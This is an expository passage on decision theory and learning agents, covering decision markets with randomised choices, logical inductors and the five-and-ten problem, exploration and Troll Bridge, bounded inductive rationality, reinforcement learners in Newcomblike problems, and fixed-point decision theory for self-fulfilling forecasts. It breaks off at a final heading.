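*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets where the organiser always takes the option with the highest estimate, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose the published estimates are 55% for coin A, which is correct, and 60% for coin B, which the trader knows should be 44%. If she corrects B to 44%, the organiser flips A and cancels the market on B, so she earns nothing. If she lowers B only to 56%, the organiser flips B, and she earns an average of $100 × (0.16² − 0.12²) = $1.12.

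Yiling Chen and co-authors found a way to make honesty pay. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, the organiser chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and may give nearly all of the probability to the option with the best forecast. The payments then need what *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) calls importance weighting, which means dividing each payment by the probability of the option that the organiser took. If option i has probability πᵢ and the ordinary payment for it is sᵢ, its contribution to the trader's expected earnings is

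πᵢ × (sᵢ / πᵢ) = sᵢ

The probabilities cancel, so she expects to earn as much as if the organiser tested every option, and she gains nothing by influencing the choice. Suppose the organiser flips the leading coin 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Correcting B to 44% now earns an average of $2.56, while lowering it to 56% still earns only $1.12.

The same weighting removes the bias in the bronze bull example. Even if the organiser approved the statue with probability 99% in good times and 1% in bad times, dividing by those probabilities would give good and bad times equal weight in the price. Approval would be worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70 and rejection 75. Rasmont's claim that no payment structure can reward knowledge of causes and also let decision-makers act on it is too strong if taken literally, because the organiser here follows the better forecast 99% of the time. But the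 result of Chen and colleagues covers only traders who care only about their payments and don't plan to profit later by misleading others now. It also requires that forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of option.

### What the random choices cost

If the organiser takes an option only 1% of the time, its payments must be 100 times larger than if it were certain to be taken. Suppose the honest trader lowers the estimated chance of heads for coin B from 60% to 44%. If B is certain to be flipped, she wins $16.64 on tails and loses $15.36 on heads. If the organiser flips B only 1% of the time, those amounts must rise to $1,664 and $1,536 when B is flipped. The trader's average profit is still $2.56, but she needs 100 times as much money to cover her possible loss, and the organiser needs 100 times as much to pay her possible winnings.

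The organiser can reduce these payments by taking the worse option more often. Flipping B 10% of the time multiplies payments by only 10, but it lowers the chance of heads by 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.11. A single agent that tests its own options by occasionally choosing at random faces a similar trade-off. With coins the loss is trivial, but few governments would agree to move troops 1% of the time to keep forecasters honest.

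The organiser must also be willing to carry out the random choice. Once the market has closed, the organiser has the forecasts and gains nothing more by taking an option that everyone expects to be bad, much like the woman with the toxin after she has been paid. If traders expect the organiser to back out, they expect bets on that option to be cancelled, so they have no reason to forecast its outcome honestly.

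Rasmont's other objection concerns people who want a particular decision for its own sake. Suppose an organiser settles contracts only in the 1% of cases where it chooses between two contractors by coin toss. In the other 99% it refunds all bets but still gives the work to the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor, Pork, Inc., can buy contracts on itself to keep their price high. It then wins the work through its price 79.2% of the time, and its bets stand only 0.5% of the time. Even if it loses its whole stake whenever its bets stand, it can afford to bet nearly 160 times what the work is worth. An outsider who knows that the other contractor is better would have to match those bets, and would usually get only a refund.

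A commenter on Rasmont's essay suggested reducing the outsider's costs with "lottery collateral", a claim that pays $1 only if the random case occurs. If that case has a probability of 0.5%, the claim should cost about half a cent, so the outsider could back a $1 bet without locking up a dollar. The seller of the claims would still need enough money to pay out, but could spread the risk by selling claims on many unrelated markets. Rasmont had objected to letting traders pay only if their bets stand, because some might default. Lottery collateral avoids this problem if the seller is reliable. Outsiders can then oppose Pork, Inc. more cheaply, but the organiser still has to make some decisions by coin toss.

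## Agents that learn only from the options they take

An agent can form its beliefs by running a betting market inside itself. Like the organiser of a decision market, it then has no way to settle bets about the options it rejects. Most learning agents have some form of this problem, even without a market, because they see only the results of what they do.

### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor is a market of this kind, designed to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that logically implies it, and every provable claim follows from 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner who follows the theory must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. Garrabrant,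 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace this requirement with a weaker one about betting.

Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A theorem-prover adds newly proved sentences to a list. The traders are programs that place orders to buy and sell shares based on each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that such a market can be computed for any theorem-prover.

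This condition has many consequences. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10% as n grows, assuming that no fast program can guess the digits. If the price stayed at 30% for large n, a trader could sell those shares and profit forever. The price of a sentence also can't swing up and down forever, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

These guarantees barely constrain early prices, as the difficulty with UDT showed. A lemma in *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper that introduced the idea, implies that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor.

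### A bet that never loses

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a logical inductor the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, every day. The agent compares the market's expected payoff for each note, conditional on taking it, and takes the $10 unless the $5 has the higher expected payoff. These expectations come from conditional contracts, which the market cancels if the agent doesn't take the note they are conditional on. Ideally, the agent would learn to take the $10.

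But suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that the $5 note is worth $5 and that the $10 note, if taken, would be worth nothing. It has enough money to set both prices, so the agent takes the $5. The bet on the $5 note is correct, and the market cancels the bet on the $10 note. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Garrabrant concludes that with some logical inductors, the agent ends up always taking the $5.

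Competition doesn't correct the price, even though it is far too low. A trader that knows the true value of the $10 note can buy the underpriced contracts, but it gets a refund too, so it can't profit from the error or earn the money it would need to move the price. In a decision market, traders' expectations about what the organiser will learn can bias the price of a rejected option, but here the price can be arbitrary.

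A commenter asked whether such a rich trader is typical of the difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to predict in detail, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects problems found this way to matter for very capable agents, though he calls that a difficult question. He also pointed out a simple remedy for the five-and-ten problem itself. A market that follows the basic rules of logic and gives probability 1 to whatever the theorem-prover has proved will price the $10 note correctly. But this remedy doesn't work for the problems the example is meant to represent, where the agent can't prove what its options would lead to and has to generalise from experience.

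The same commenter suggested subsidising traders who bet that the agent might take each option, so that the market always gives every option some minimum probability. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader still wouldn't lose anything, because its bet on the $10 note loses money only if the agent sometimes takes that note. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes rewarding traders for predicting what would have followed from each action the agent could have taken. This scheme still needs something to compare the predictions with when the agent takes another action.

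### Exploration

The standard remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking each option to test its estimate. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes a note whenever the market's probability that it will take that note falls below some small number ε, and otherwise chooses as before. If the market's probability that the agent will take the $10 falls too low, the agent takes it, and the rich trader finally loses money on its false bet. This agent learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

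The exploration rule is related to the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any option that it proves it won't take. *Troll Bridge* describes steps from the chicken rule to exploration. An agent that assigns probabilities can take any option to which it assigns probability zero. In the next version, it takes any option to which it assigns a probability below ε, and in the last, it takes options at random with probability ε. The chicken rule keeps an agent's logical reasoning about each option sensible, while exploration gives the agent experience on which to base its estimates.

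Exploration sometimes makes an agent take an option it knows is bad. With ε set at 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions will do this about 100 times, and one of those times could be disastrous. Lowering ε reduces the danger but slows the agent's learning.

Garrabrant thinks a second fault is more serious. An agent that explores can take an option either because it looks best or because the exploration rule told it to, and the consequences may differ. He shows this with a problem in which the payoff in dollars, leaving out a scaling factor, is

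U = A + 100 · P(A = 5)

Here A is the value of the note the agent takes, and P(A = 5) is the probability that the agent's own market gives to its taking the $5. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. The payoffs are roughly as follows:

| | Market expects $5 | Market expects $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | $105 | $5 |
| Take the $10 | $110 | $10 |

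Suppose the agent usually takes the $5 and collects $105. Occasionally it explores and takes the $10. The market didn't predict this, so the agent receives $110 and learns that the $10 is better. As it switches, the market comes to expect the $10, and the payoff falls to $10. Exploring the $5 now pays only $5, so the agent has no reason to switch back. It ends up with $10 a round when it could have had $105.

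The same thing happens when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect the agent's exploratory defections, so they earn a high reward. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both do worse than when they cooperated.

In both cases exploration works like a randomised trial. It breaks the connection between the agent's act and whatever the predictor knows about the agent, so an agent that calculates as EDT does learns the values that CDT would give. A causal theorist can regard this as a success, since the $10 note is worth $5 more regardless of the market's prediction. Garrabrant counts it as a failure because what the agent learns leaves it with $95 less.

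The result also depends on whether the predictor can foresee when the agent explores. If it can, it would reward exploratory choices of the $5 and penalise exploratory choices of the $10. The agent would then receive $105 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10, so it should learn to take the $5.

### A troll that punishes exploration

Unlike an agent that acts only on proofs, one that weighs probabilities should be able to cross the troll's bridge. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will collapse, crossing is worth

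0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

and staying is worth 0. *Troll Bridge* argues that such an agent still won't cross.

The agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, which is a version of the chicken rule. If its probability of staying is zero, it stays. Otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let C again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The agent's logic supports this argument:

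1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing, unless its probability of crossing is zero.
3. It wouldn't cross if it expected −10, so its probability of crossing must be zero, and it has crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll destroys the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

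The agent is therefore certain that crossing leads to collapse, so it would refuse to cross even if the collapse meant a loss of only 0.000001. It gives no weight to the gain of 10 because it sees no chance of getting it.

Trying the bridge at random doesn't solve the agent's problem, because the troll punishes crossing for bad reasons, and exploration isn't a good reason. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores, and the troll also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. In the third step, the agent must then have crossed either because of the chicken rule or because it was exploring. The bridge collapses in both cases, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

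*Troll Bridge* claims that the result extends to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor, but omits the proof, which is more complicated. This agent may cross for a long time, receiving 10 on each ordinary crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. When it finds the Löbian proof, it stops crossing despite its long record of good results, because it gives proofs priority over experience.

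An agent that learns from rewards without doing any logic can also fail here, but it doesn't have to. If it starts out expecting the worst, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge collapses every time. An agent that starts out optimistic crosses on purpose from the beginning and never has a reason to stop. If a different troll punished every crossing not already justified by a history of safe ones, no agent could build up that history, and learning to stay away would be sensible.

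### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round, the agent chooses one of the available options, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory neither relies on random exploration nor defines rewards for the options the agent doesn't take.

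The agent draws on a list of hypotheses. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to do what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. A rational agent has to meet two requirements:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
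- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often, and its record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Neither requirement is enough alone, because an agent could avoid overestimation by always estimating 0, or satisfy coverage by always estimating 1. An agent that meets both must earn as much as any hypothesis whose reward predictions are reliable.

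An auction can satisfy both. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and, in each round, bids the smaller of its wealth and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and can't win again until it recovers. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round so that it gets further chances. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

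In this auction, no hypothesis can keep the agent from taking the $10 note by promising a low reward for it. Suppose the $5 note gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note gives a reward of 1. A hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 loses the auction. One that promises 1 will eventually have enough money to outbid those that recommend the $5, and the agent then takes the $10 and receives the promised reward. Garrabrant's rich trader kept its money because the market cancelled its pessimistic bet. In the auction, only optimistic promises influence the choice, and a winning promise is tested because the agent takes the option it recommends.

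However, the waiting time can be enormous. Oesterheld and his co-authors suggest, for example, paying hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. If the $5 already attracts a steady bid of 0.5, the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save that much. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets their conditions and would cut the wait to about 660 rounds, but it would also fund more tests of bad hypotheses.

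Promises also prevent a subtler error, which arises when policies are tested in different rounds. Suppose the agent picks one of several numbers and receives it as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only when every number is below 0.5, that policy may look worse than the second. Comparing each policy's rewards with its promises for the same rounds removes the bias.

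### What the theory guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can run a suitable agent for any list of hypotheses that a computer can generate, provided the hypotheses share a limit on running time. The agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

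A second theorem shows that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least some known amount whenever it is taken, the agent earns at least that amount on average in the long run. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of exactly the guaranteed amount. The actual reward never falls short of this prediction, so the hypothesis's record can't fall without limit, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the guarantee. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward is at least that high too.

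A similar result covers options whose payoffs an agent with limited computing power can't predict. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure payment and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above.

One application of the theory is a simplified Adversarial Offer. The sure option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would contradict itself. If it knew it was going to take the sure option, the risky one would be worth more, and if it knew it was going to take the risky option, the sure one would be worth more. The learning agent avoids this contradiction. The risky option pays 0 every time the agent takes it,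 and the sure option always pays the promised 0.5, so the agent takes the sure option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The same theorem covers the original Adversarial Offer if the seller repeats it with the same accuracy each time. Declining guarantees the buyer $0 and buying loses money on average, so he learns to decline almost always. Declining isn't ratifiable, but that doesn't affect the result because nobody tests what a box would have paid a buyer who declined.

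Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. That result depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. In Garrabrant's version, taking the $10 guarantees $5 more than taking the $5, whatever probability the market has announced. If the hypotheses can take that probability into account, the theorem about guaranteed payoffs implies that the agent will nearly always take the $10, so it too will end up with $10 instead of $105. The theory removes the rich trader's advantage but doesn't help when the prediction is a known number that the agent's current choice doesn't change.

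It would be possible to require random choices instead, as much of the research on learning does. A common standard there is that the agent's average regret, the amount by which the best option would have beaten its choice, should fall to zero. In the simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that can't randomise always has a regret of 0.5. Oesterheld and his co-authors don't want a theory of rationality to depend on having a source of randomness, and they also think that regret is sometimes the wrong thing to minimise. In their example, an agent takes option 1 with probability p, and the options pay

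option 1: 0.25 + 0.5p

option 2: 0.25 + 0.75p

Always taking option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking option 2 earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimised regret would therefore give up two thirds of its reward to make the option it doesn't take less attractive. A causal theorist may not accept this as a criticism of minimising regret, because option 2 is better for any fixed p.

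The theory guarantees nothing about any single decision, because both of its requirements concern the limit. An agent could accept the Adversarial Offer a million times in a row and still satisfy them. Someone who meets Newcomb's predictor only once gets no advice, except perhaps by imagining what she would have learned from many such meetings. The authors accept this limitation, saying that no theory could tell us at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture, and that learning to do well eventually is a more modest goal that can be met. Their agents also care only about the reward in the current round, so the theory doesn't cover giving up reward now to gain more in later rounds.

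### Reinforcement learners and ratifiable policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from rewards. Many of these agents estimate the value of each action and adjust the estimate towards the rewards that follow. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try others. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such agents learn when rewards depend on their policy (the probabilities with which they take each action) as well as their actions. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues studied a related setting in which the environment can simulate the agent.

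Bell and co-authors use self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may do better. But once many careful cars are on the road and everyone knows that they are timid, other drivers may start cutting in front of them. The trial missed this effect of being known as a careful driver because it measured only the effect of driving carefully for a day.

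Their version of Newcomb's problem is simple enough to calculate. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But at any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, and the agent observes this difference when it explores.

The main theorem is that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. This requires that the agent eventually take the actions with the highest estimates almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If it converged to a policy under which some other action was better, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would move away from that policy. In this Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so an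 agent whose policy converges earns 5 instead of 10.

This result depends on exploration. If an agent stops exploring, only its estimates for the actions it keeps taking need to be accurate. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy then has to meet a weaker condition: all the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this condition. An agent that doesn't explore can therefore keep taking one box, a good policy that exploration would have destroyed, or keep taking the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, a bad policy that exploration would have corrected.

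If rewards change smoothly with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, by a fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's, but the agent may still never reach it. In Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10 and death 0, the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to go to each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. A common kind of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability ε it does something else. It never divides its choices evenly, so it can't converge. With ε at 1%, Death nearly always finds the learner, whose expected reward is about 0.2 whichever city it currently prefers.

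A *softmax* agent gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values, and favours the action with the highest estimate more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version of Death in Damascus in which being found in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

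Slow cooling isn't always enough. The authors constructed a case with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. When a softmax agent gets close to that policy, the rewards push it away again, and the authors prove that under mild assumptions its policy almost certainly never settles. A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In experiments, ε-greedy agents kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and stayed with each for longer and longer. Even the proportion of rounds in which they had played rock didn't settle. The authors believe it never would, but have no proof.

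They think value-based learning may still work, because most real environments depend only partly on an agent's policy, and the ratifiable policy is sometimes also the best one. They suggest extending these methods to detect and correct the failures, or having agents learn the value of whole policies.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can contain several probability distributions without assigning them probabilities. The agent values each policy under the distribution that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest value.

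This caution makes the agent less likely to try a disastrous option, but it can increase regret when such options are rare. In one experiment, the better of two options could be a trap with a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained the trap but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% did, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

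In Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, the new agent follows the best policy, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. But Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. It avoids the trap of ratifiable policies by calculating how the prediction depends on its policy, which Bell's agents would have had to discover from experience.

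## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Bell's learners earned rewards that depended on how likely they were to take each action. A public forecast creates a similar dependence, because people read it and respond. Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p of a run on a certain bank, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once. The higher the number, the more readers withdraw. Let b(p) be the actual chance of a run once the paper has announced p, and suppose that

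b(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The announcement is accurate if b(p) = p. The fixed points, where this holds, are 0, 0.5 and 1. The paper can't choose between them by studying the bank more closely, because the forecast itself helps settle the outcome, and each of the three would be correct if the paper announced it.

Suppose the paper starts by announcing 0.6. The chance of a run is then 0.648, so the paper corrects its forecast to that. Readers respond to the new number, and the chance rises to about 0.716, then 0.803, then 0.899, and on towards 1. If the paper starts at 0.4 instead, the same process takes it to 0.352, 0.284 and on towards 0. The fixed points 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because repeated correction carries nearby forecasts towards them. The fixed point 0.5 is *repelling*. A fixed point attracts if the slope of b there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is outside that range. At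 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a forecast that is off by 0.01 moves the true chance by about 0.015, and correcting the forecast widens the gap.

### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and others developed, tells an agent to use this freedom. In FixDT, a belief is a function from probabilities to probabilities. It takes any set of probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the ones that would be correct if the agent adopted them. An ordinary belief about tomorrow's weather is a function that returns the same answer whatever the input, so it has just one fixed point. The theory makes two demands:

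- The agent must settle on probabilities p for which b(p) = p.
- If several qualify, it must choose the ones that give it the highest expected utility.

If the newspaper wants only to prevent a run, and a run has a utility of −100, the three accurate forecasts have expected utilities of 0, −50 and −100, so it should announce a 0% chance of a run.

The first demand is impossible to meet if b has no fixed point, so FixDT also requires b to be continuous. With a single probability, continuity guarantees a fixed point because the graph of b starts on or above the diagonal line b(p) = p at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so an unbroken curve must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several probabilities.

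Continuity rules out some beliefs that seem correct. Consider the sentence "this sentence has probability below one half". If the agent gives it a probability below 0.5, it is true and should have probability 1. Otherwise it is false and should have probability 0, so no probability is accurate. FixDT replaces the sudden drop with a steep slope, say from 1 at 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, which gives a fixed point at 0.5. The slope can represent a limit on self-knowledge, since an agent that can't measure its own probabilities exactly can't respond to an exact threshold. This fixed point strongly repels nearby guesses. Repeated correction takes a first guess of 0.501 to 0.45, then to 1, and then back and forth between 0 and 1. The agent therefore has to search for its fixed points and can't rely on the gradual adjustment that Skyrms described.

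An inaccurate belief might do more good than any accurate one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe another bank, for which

b(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The accurate forecasts here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the best of them leaves a 10% chance of a run. Announcing 0 would reduce that chance to 8.1%. A defender of FixDT can answer that nobody can *believe* 0 just because doing so would lower the chance. An agent that adopts 0 to lower the chance to 8.1% really expects 8.1%. If the world responds to what the agent really expects, the chance is then about 9.3%, and further corrections bring it back to 10%. This defends the accuracy requirement for beliefs, but a newspaper willing to lie can still print 0.

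### Leaps, placebos and imps

The philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what it is rational, rather than useful, to believe in such cases. In her example Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of succeeding equals his confidence that he will. Here b(p) = p, so any degree of confidence matches the chance. Certainty is the most accurate, but certainty of falling is as accurate as certainty of landing safely. FixDT breaks the tie using Bob's interest in staying alive. Similarly, a sick person who knows that a pill is a placebo, and that it will work if she expects it to, can correctly expect a cure.

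In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children indoors can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out. This plainly false belief would let her predict perfectly what the ten will do, reducing her total squared error from 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to 1. A theory that aims to minimise total error therefore recommends the false belief. FixDT rules it out because the child is there whatever Emily thinks, so every fixed point includes the belief that the child is there.

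### Deciding by predicting

FixDT does not need a separate list of acts. Suppose a robot's motor switches on when the robot is confident that it will, and otherwise stays off. "The motor will be on" and "the motor will be off" are both self-fulfilling beliefs, so the robot controls the motor by choosing which to believe. Or suppose an agent takes a $10 note with whatever probability p it believes it will, and otherwise takes a $5 note. Every p is a fixed point, with expected winnings of 5 + 5p dollars, so FixDT selects p = 1, which matches the usual advice to take the option with the higher payoff.

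*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, argues that people should choose the more productive belief about themselves. Someone who thinks she can improve herself makes the effort and improves, while someone who doubts it doesn't try, so both turn out to be right. The post also treats weakness of will as a failure to predict oneself. A commenter objected that a person can know she will stay in bed and still wish she would get up. The objection is compatible with FixDT. If she will stay in bed whatever she believes, then "I will get up" isn't a fixed point, so getting up isn't one of her options.

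The theory requires an agent to have probabilities for its own acts while it is still deciding, which some philosophers deny is possible. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) reviews the dispute. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that bets can't reveal these probabilities, though they can reveal others. Suppose staying in is worth $10 more to a woman than going out, and somebody offers her a bet that she will go out. If she stands to win more than $10, she will take the bet and go out, whether her stake is $1 or $1,000. The odds make no difference, so they can't measure how likely she thinks she is to go out. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply, as Joyce does, that the bet changes what it is meant to measure. They add that the same argument would rule out probabilities for what she will do next year, which Spohn's side usually accepts she can have.

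Spohn also argued that these probabilities serve no purpose, because a person picks the act she likes best however probable it is. Joyce thinks they accompany beliefs that do matter. To regard an act as up to her, a person must be certain that she will do it if she decides to. If she also has probabilities for what she will decide, she can't avoid having probabilities for the act. FixDT gives them a more direct role, since the robot's probability turns on the motor.

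Isaac Levi's argument is harder to answer. Someone who is sure she will choose rationally and knows which option is best must give every other option a probability of zero. Levi held that she then can't regard the others as available, so a rule for rejecting inferior options would have nothing to apply to. Joyce answers that she reaches this certainty only when her deliberation is over. He also thinks an act she is certain she won't do can remain open to her, because she could change her mind and so change her evidence about what she will do.

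Herrmann accepts the first of these answers but not the second, which he thinks gives the agent a power she is certain she will never use. On his account, people see something as under their control when they expect its probability to follow its desirability as they learn more. A woman choosing between two jobs has control in this sense while she is still finding out about them. Once she knows everything relevant, she is certain what she will do and has nothing left to deliberate about. Herrmann concedes that his account preserves deliberation but leaves no moment of genuine choice.

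*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026), a draft paper of April 2026 for the Aristotelian Society, gives a different reason to doubt Levi's inference from certainty to having no choice. Hieronymi imagines someone considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend's judgement, so she is sure too. She still hasn't made the decision, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way without forgetting the prediction. The future is open in the sense that it depends on her decision, even though she is certain how she will decide.

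Hieronymi also insists that predicting an action, however confidently, is different from deciding to do it. If scientists have put a chip in your brain that will make you choose to go for a walk, you can confidently predict the walk, but you won't set off on purpose until you decide to. You answer the question of whether you will walk by looking at the evidence, and the question of whether to walk by considering its advantages. This is a problem for FixDT if the theory simply equates predicting with deciding. But its two demands correspond fairly well to Hieronymi's two questions, because the first concerns what would be true and the second what would be worth making true. The theory also handles her example of Professor Procrastinate, who knows that he won't finish a book review he ought to write. If he would fail even when confident of success, success isn't a fixed point, and he should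 decline the invitation to write the review.

### Learning which beliefs come true

A robot with a new motor has to learn that the motor responds to the robot's beliefs. Demski doubts that a FixDT agent can reliably learn this kind of relationship, because it sees what happens only at the probabilities it adopts.

The first bank shows the difficulty. Suppose a forecaster gives half its weight to the true function b(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and half to a false hypothesis that moves every forecast halfway towards 1:

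c(p) = ½p + ½

It then looks for fixed points of the average, ½b(p) + ½c(p), and finds only one, at p = 1. The forecaster announces that a run is certain, and the run happens. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the forecaster never gets evidence against the false one and never discovers that it could have announced 0 and been right. The mistaken estimate prevents its own test, as with the rich trader's bet against the $10 note.

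An agent has a better chance of learning an attracting fixed point if its beliefs are already near one. When it announces 0.9, the chance of a run is 0.972. Hypotheses that were pulling the forecast up towards 1 gain weight, so the agent learns that 1 is a fixed point. Near a repelling fixed point, the evidence has the opposite effect. When the agent announces 0.52, runs occur about 53% of the time, so a hypothesis that correctly identifies 0.5 as a fixed point, and pulls the forecast down towards it, loses weight.

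The point that forecasts converge toward can be a bad one. For example, a news network's viewers might react so strongly to its forecasts that each week brings about 5% more bank runs than it predicted. Honest reporters would raise their forecasts to match, and the runs would increase again. The executives could tell reporters to lower every forecast by 10%, which might push events the other way. But the published numbers would no longer be the network's real probabilities, and viewers who noticed the policy could correct for it.

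Designers can sometimes choose which points attract. If a motor turns on when the robot's confidence is above a certain level and off when it is below, "on" and "off" both attract. With a perverse design, a probability of 50% attracts and the two useful settings repel, so the robot can't learn to use the motor. If the motor copies the robot's probability, no setting attracts or repels. One remedy is to make the motor favor whichever setting would benefit the robot, but if it favors that setting completely, the motor determines the setting instead of the robot.

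Commenters on the proposal were less worried. One saw nothing wrong with settling for attracting points, and described an agent that observes two switches and learns from the record which one it controls. One switch follows the agent's beliefs and the other behaves like a fair coin. Another commenter thought an agent could find repelling points by exploring, because if its beliefs push outwards everywhere on the edge of a region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can close in on it. Demski replied that a trader in the agent's internal market who holds the price at a repelling point makes no reliable profit from it and will eventually go broke.

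### Paying for accuracy

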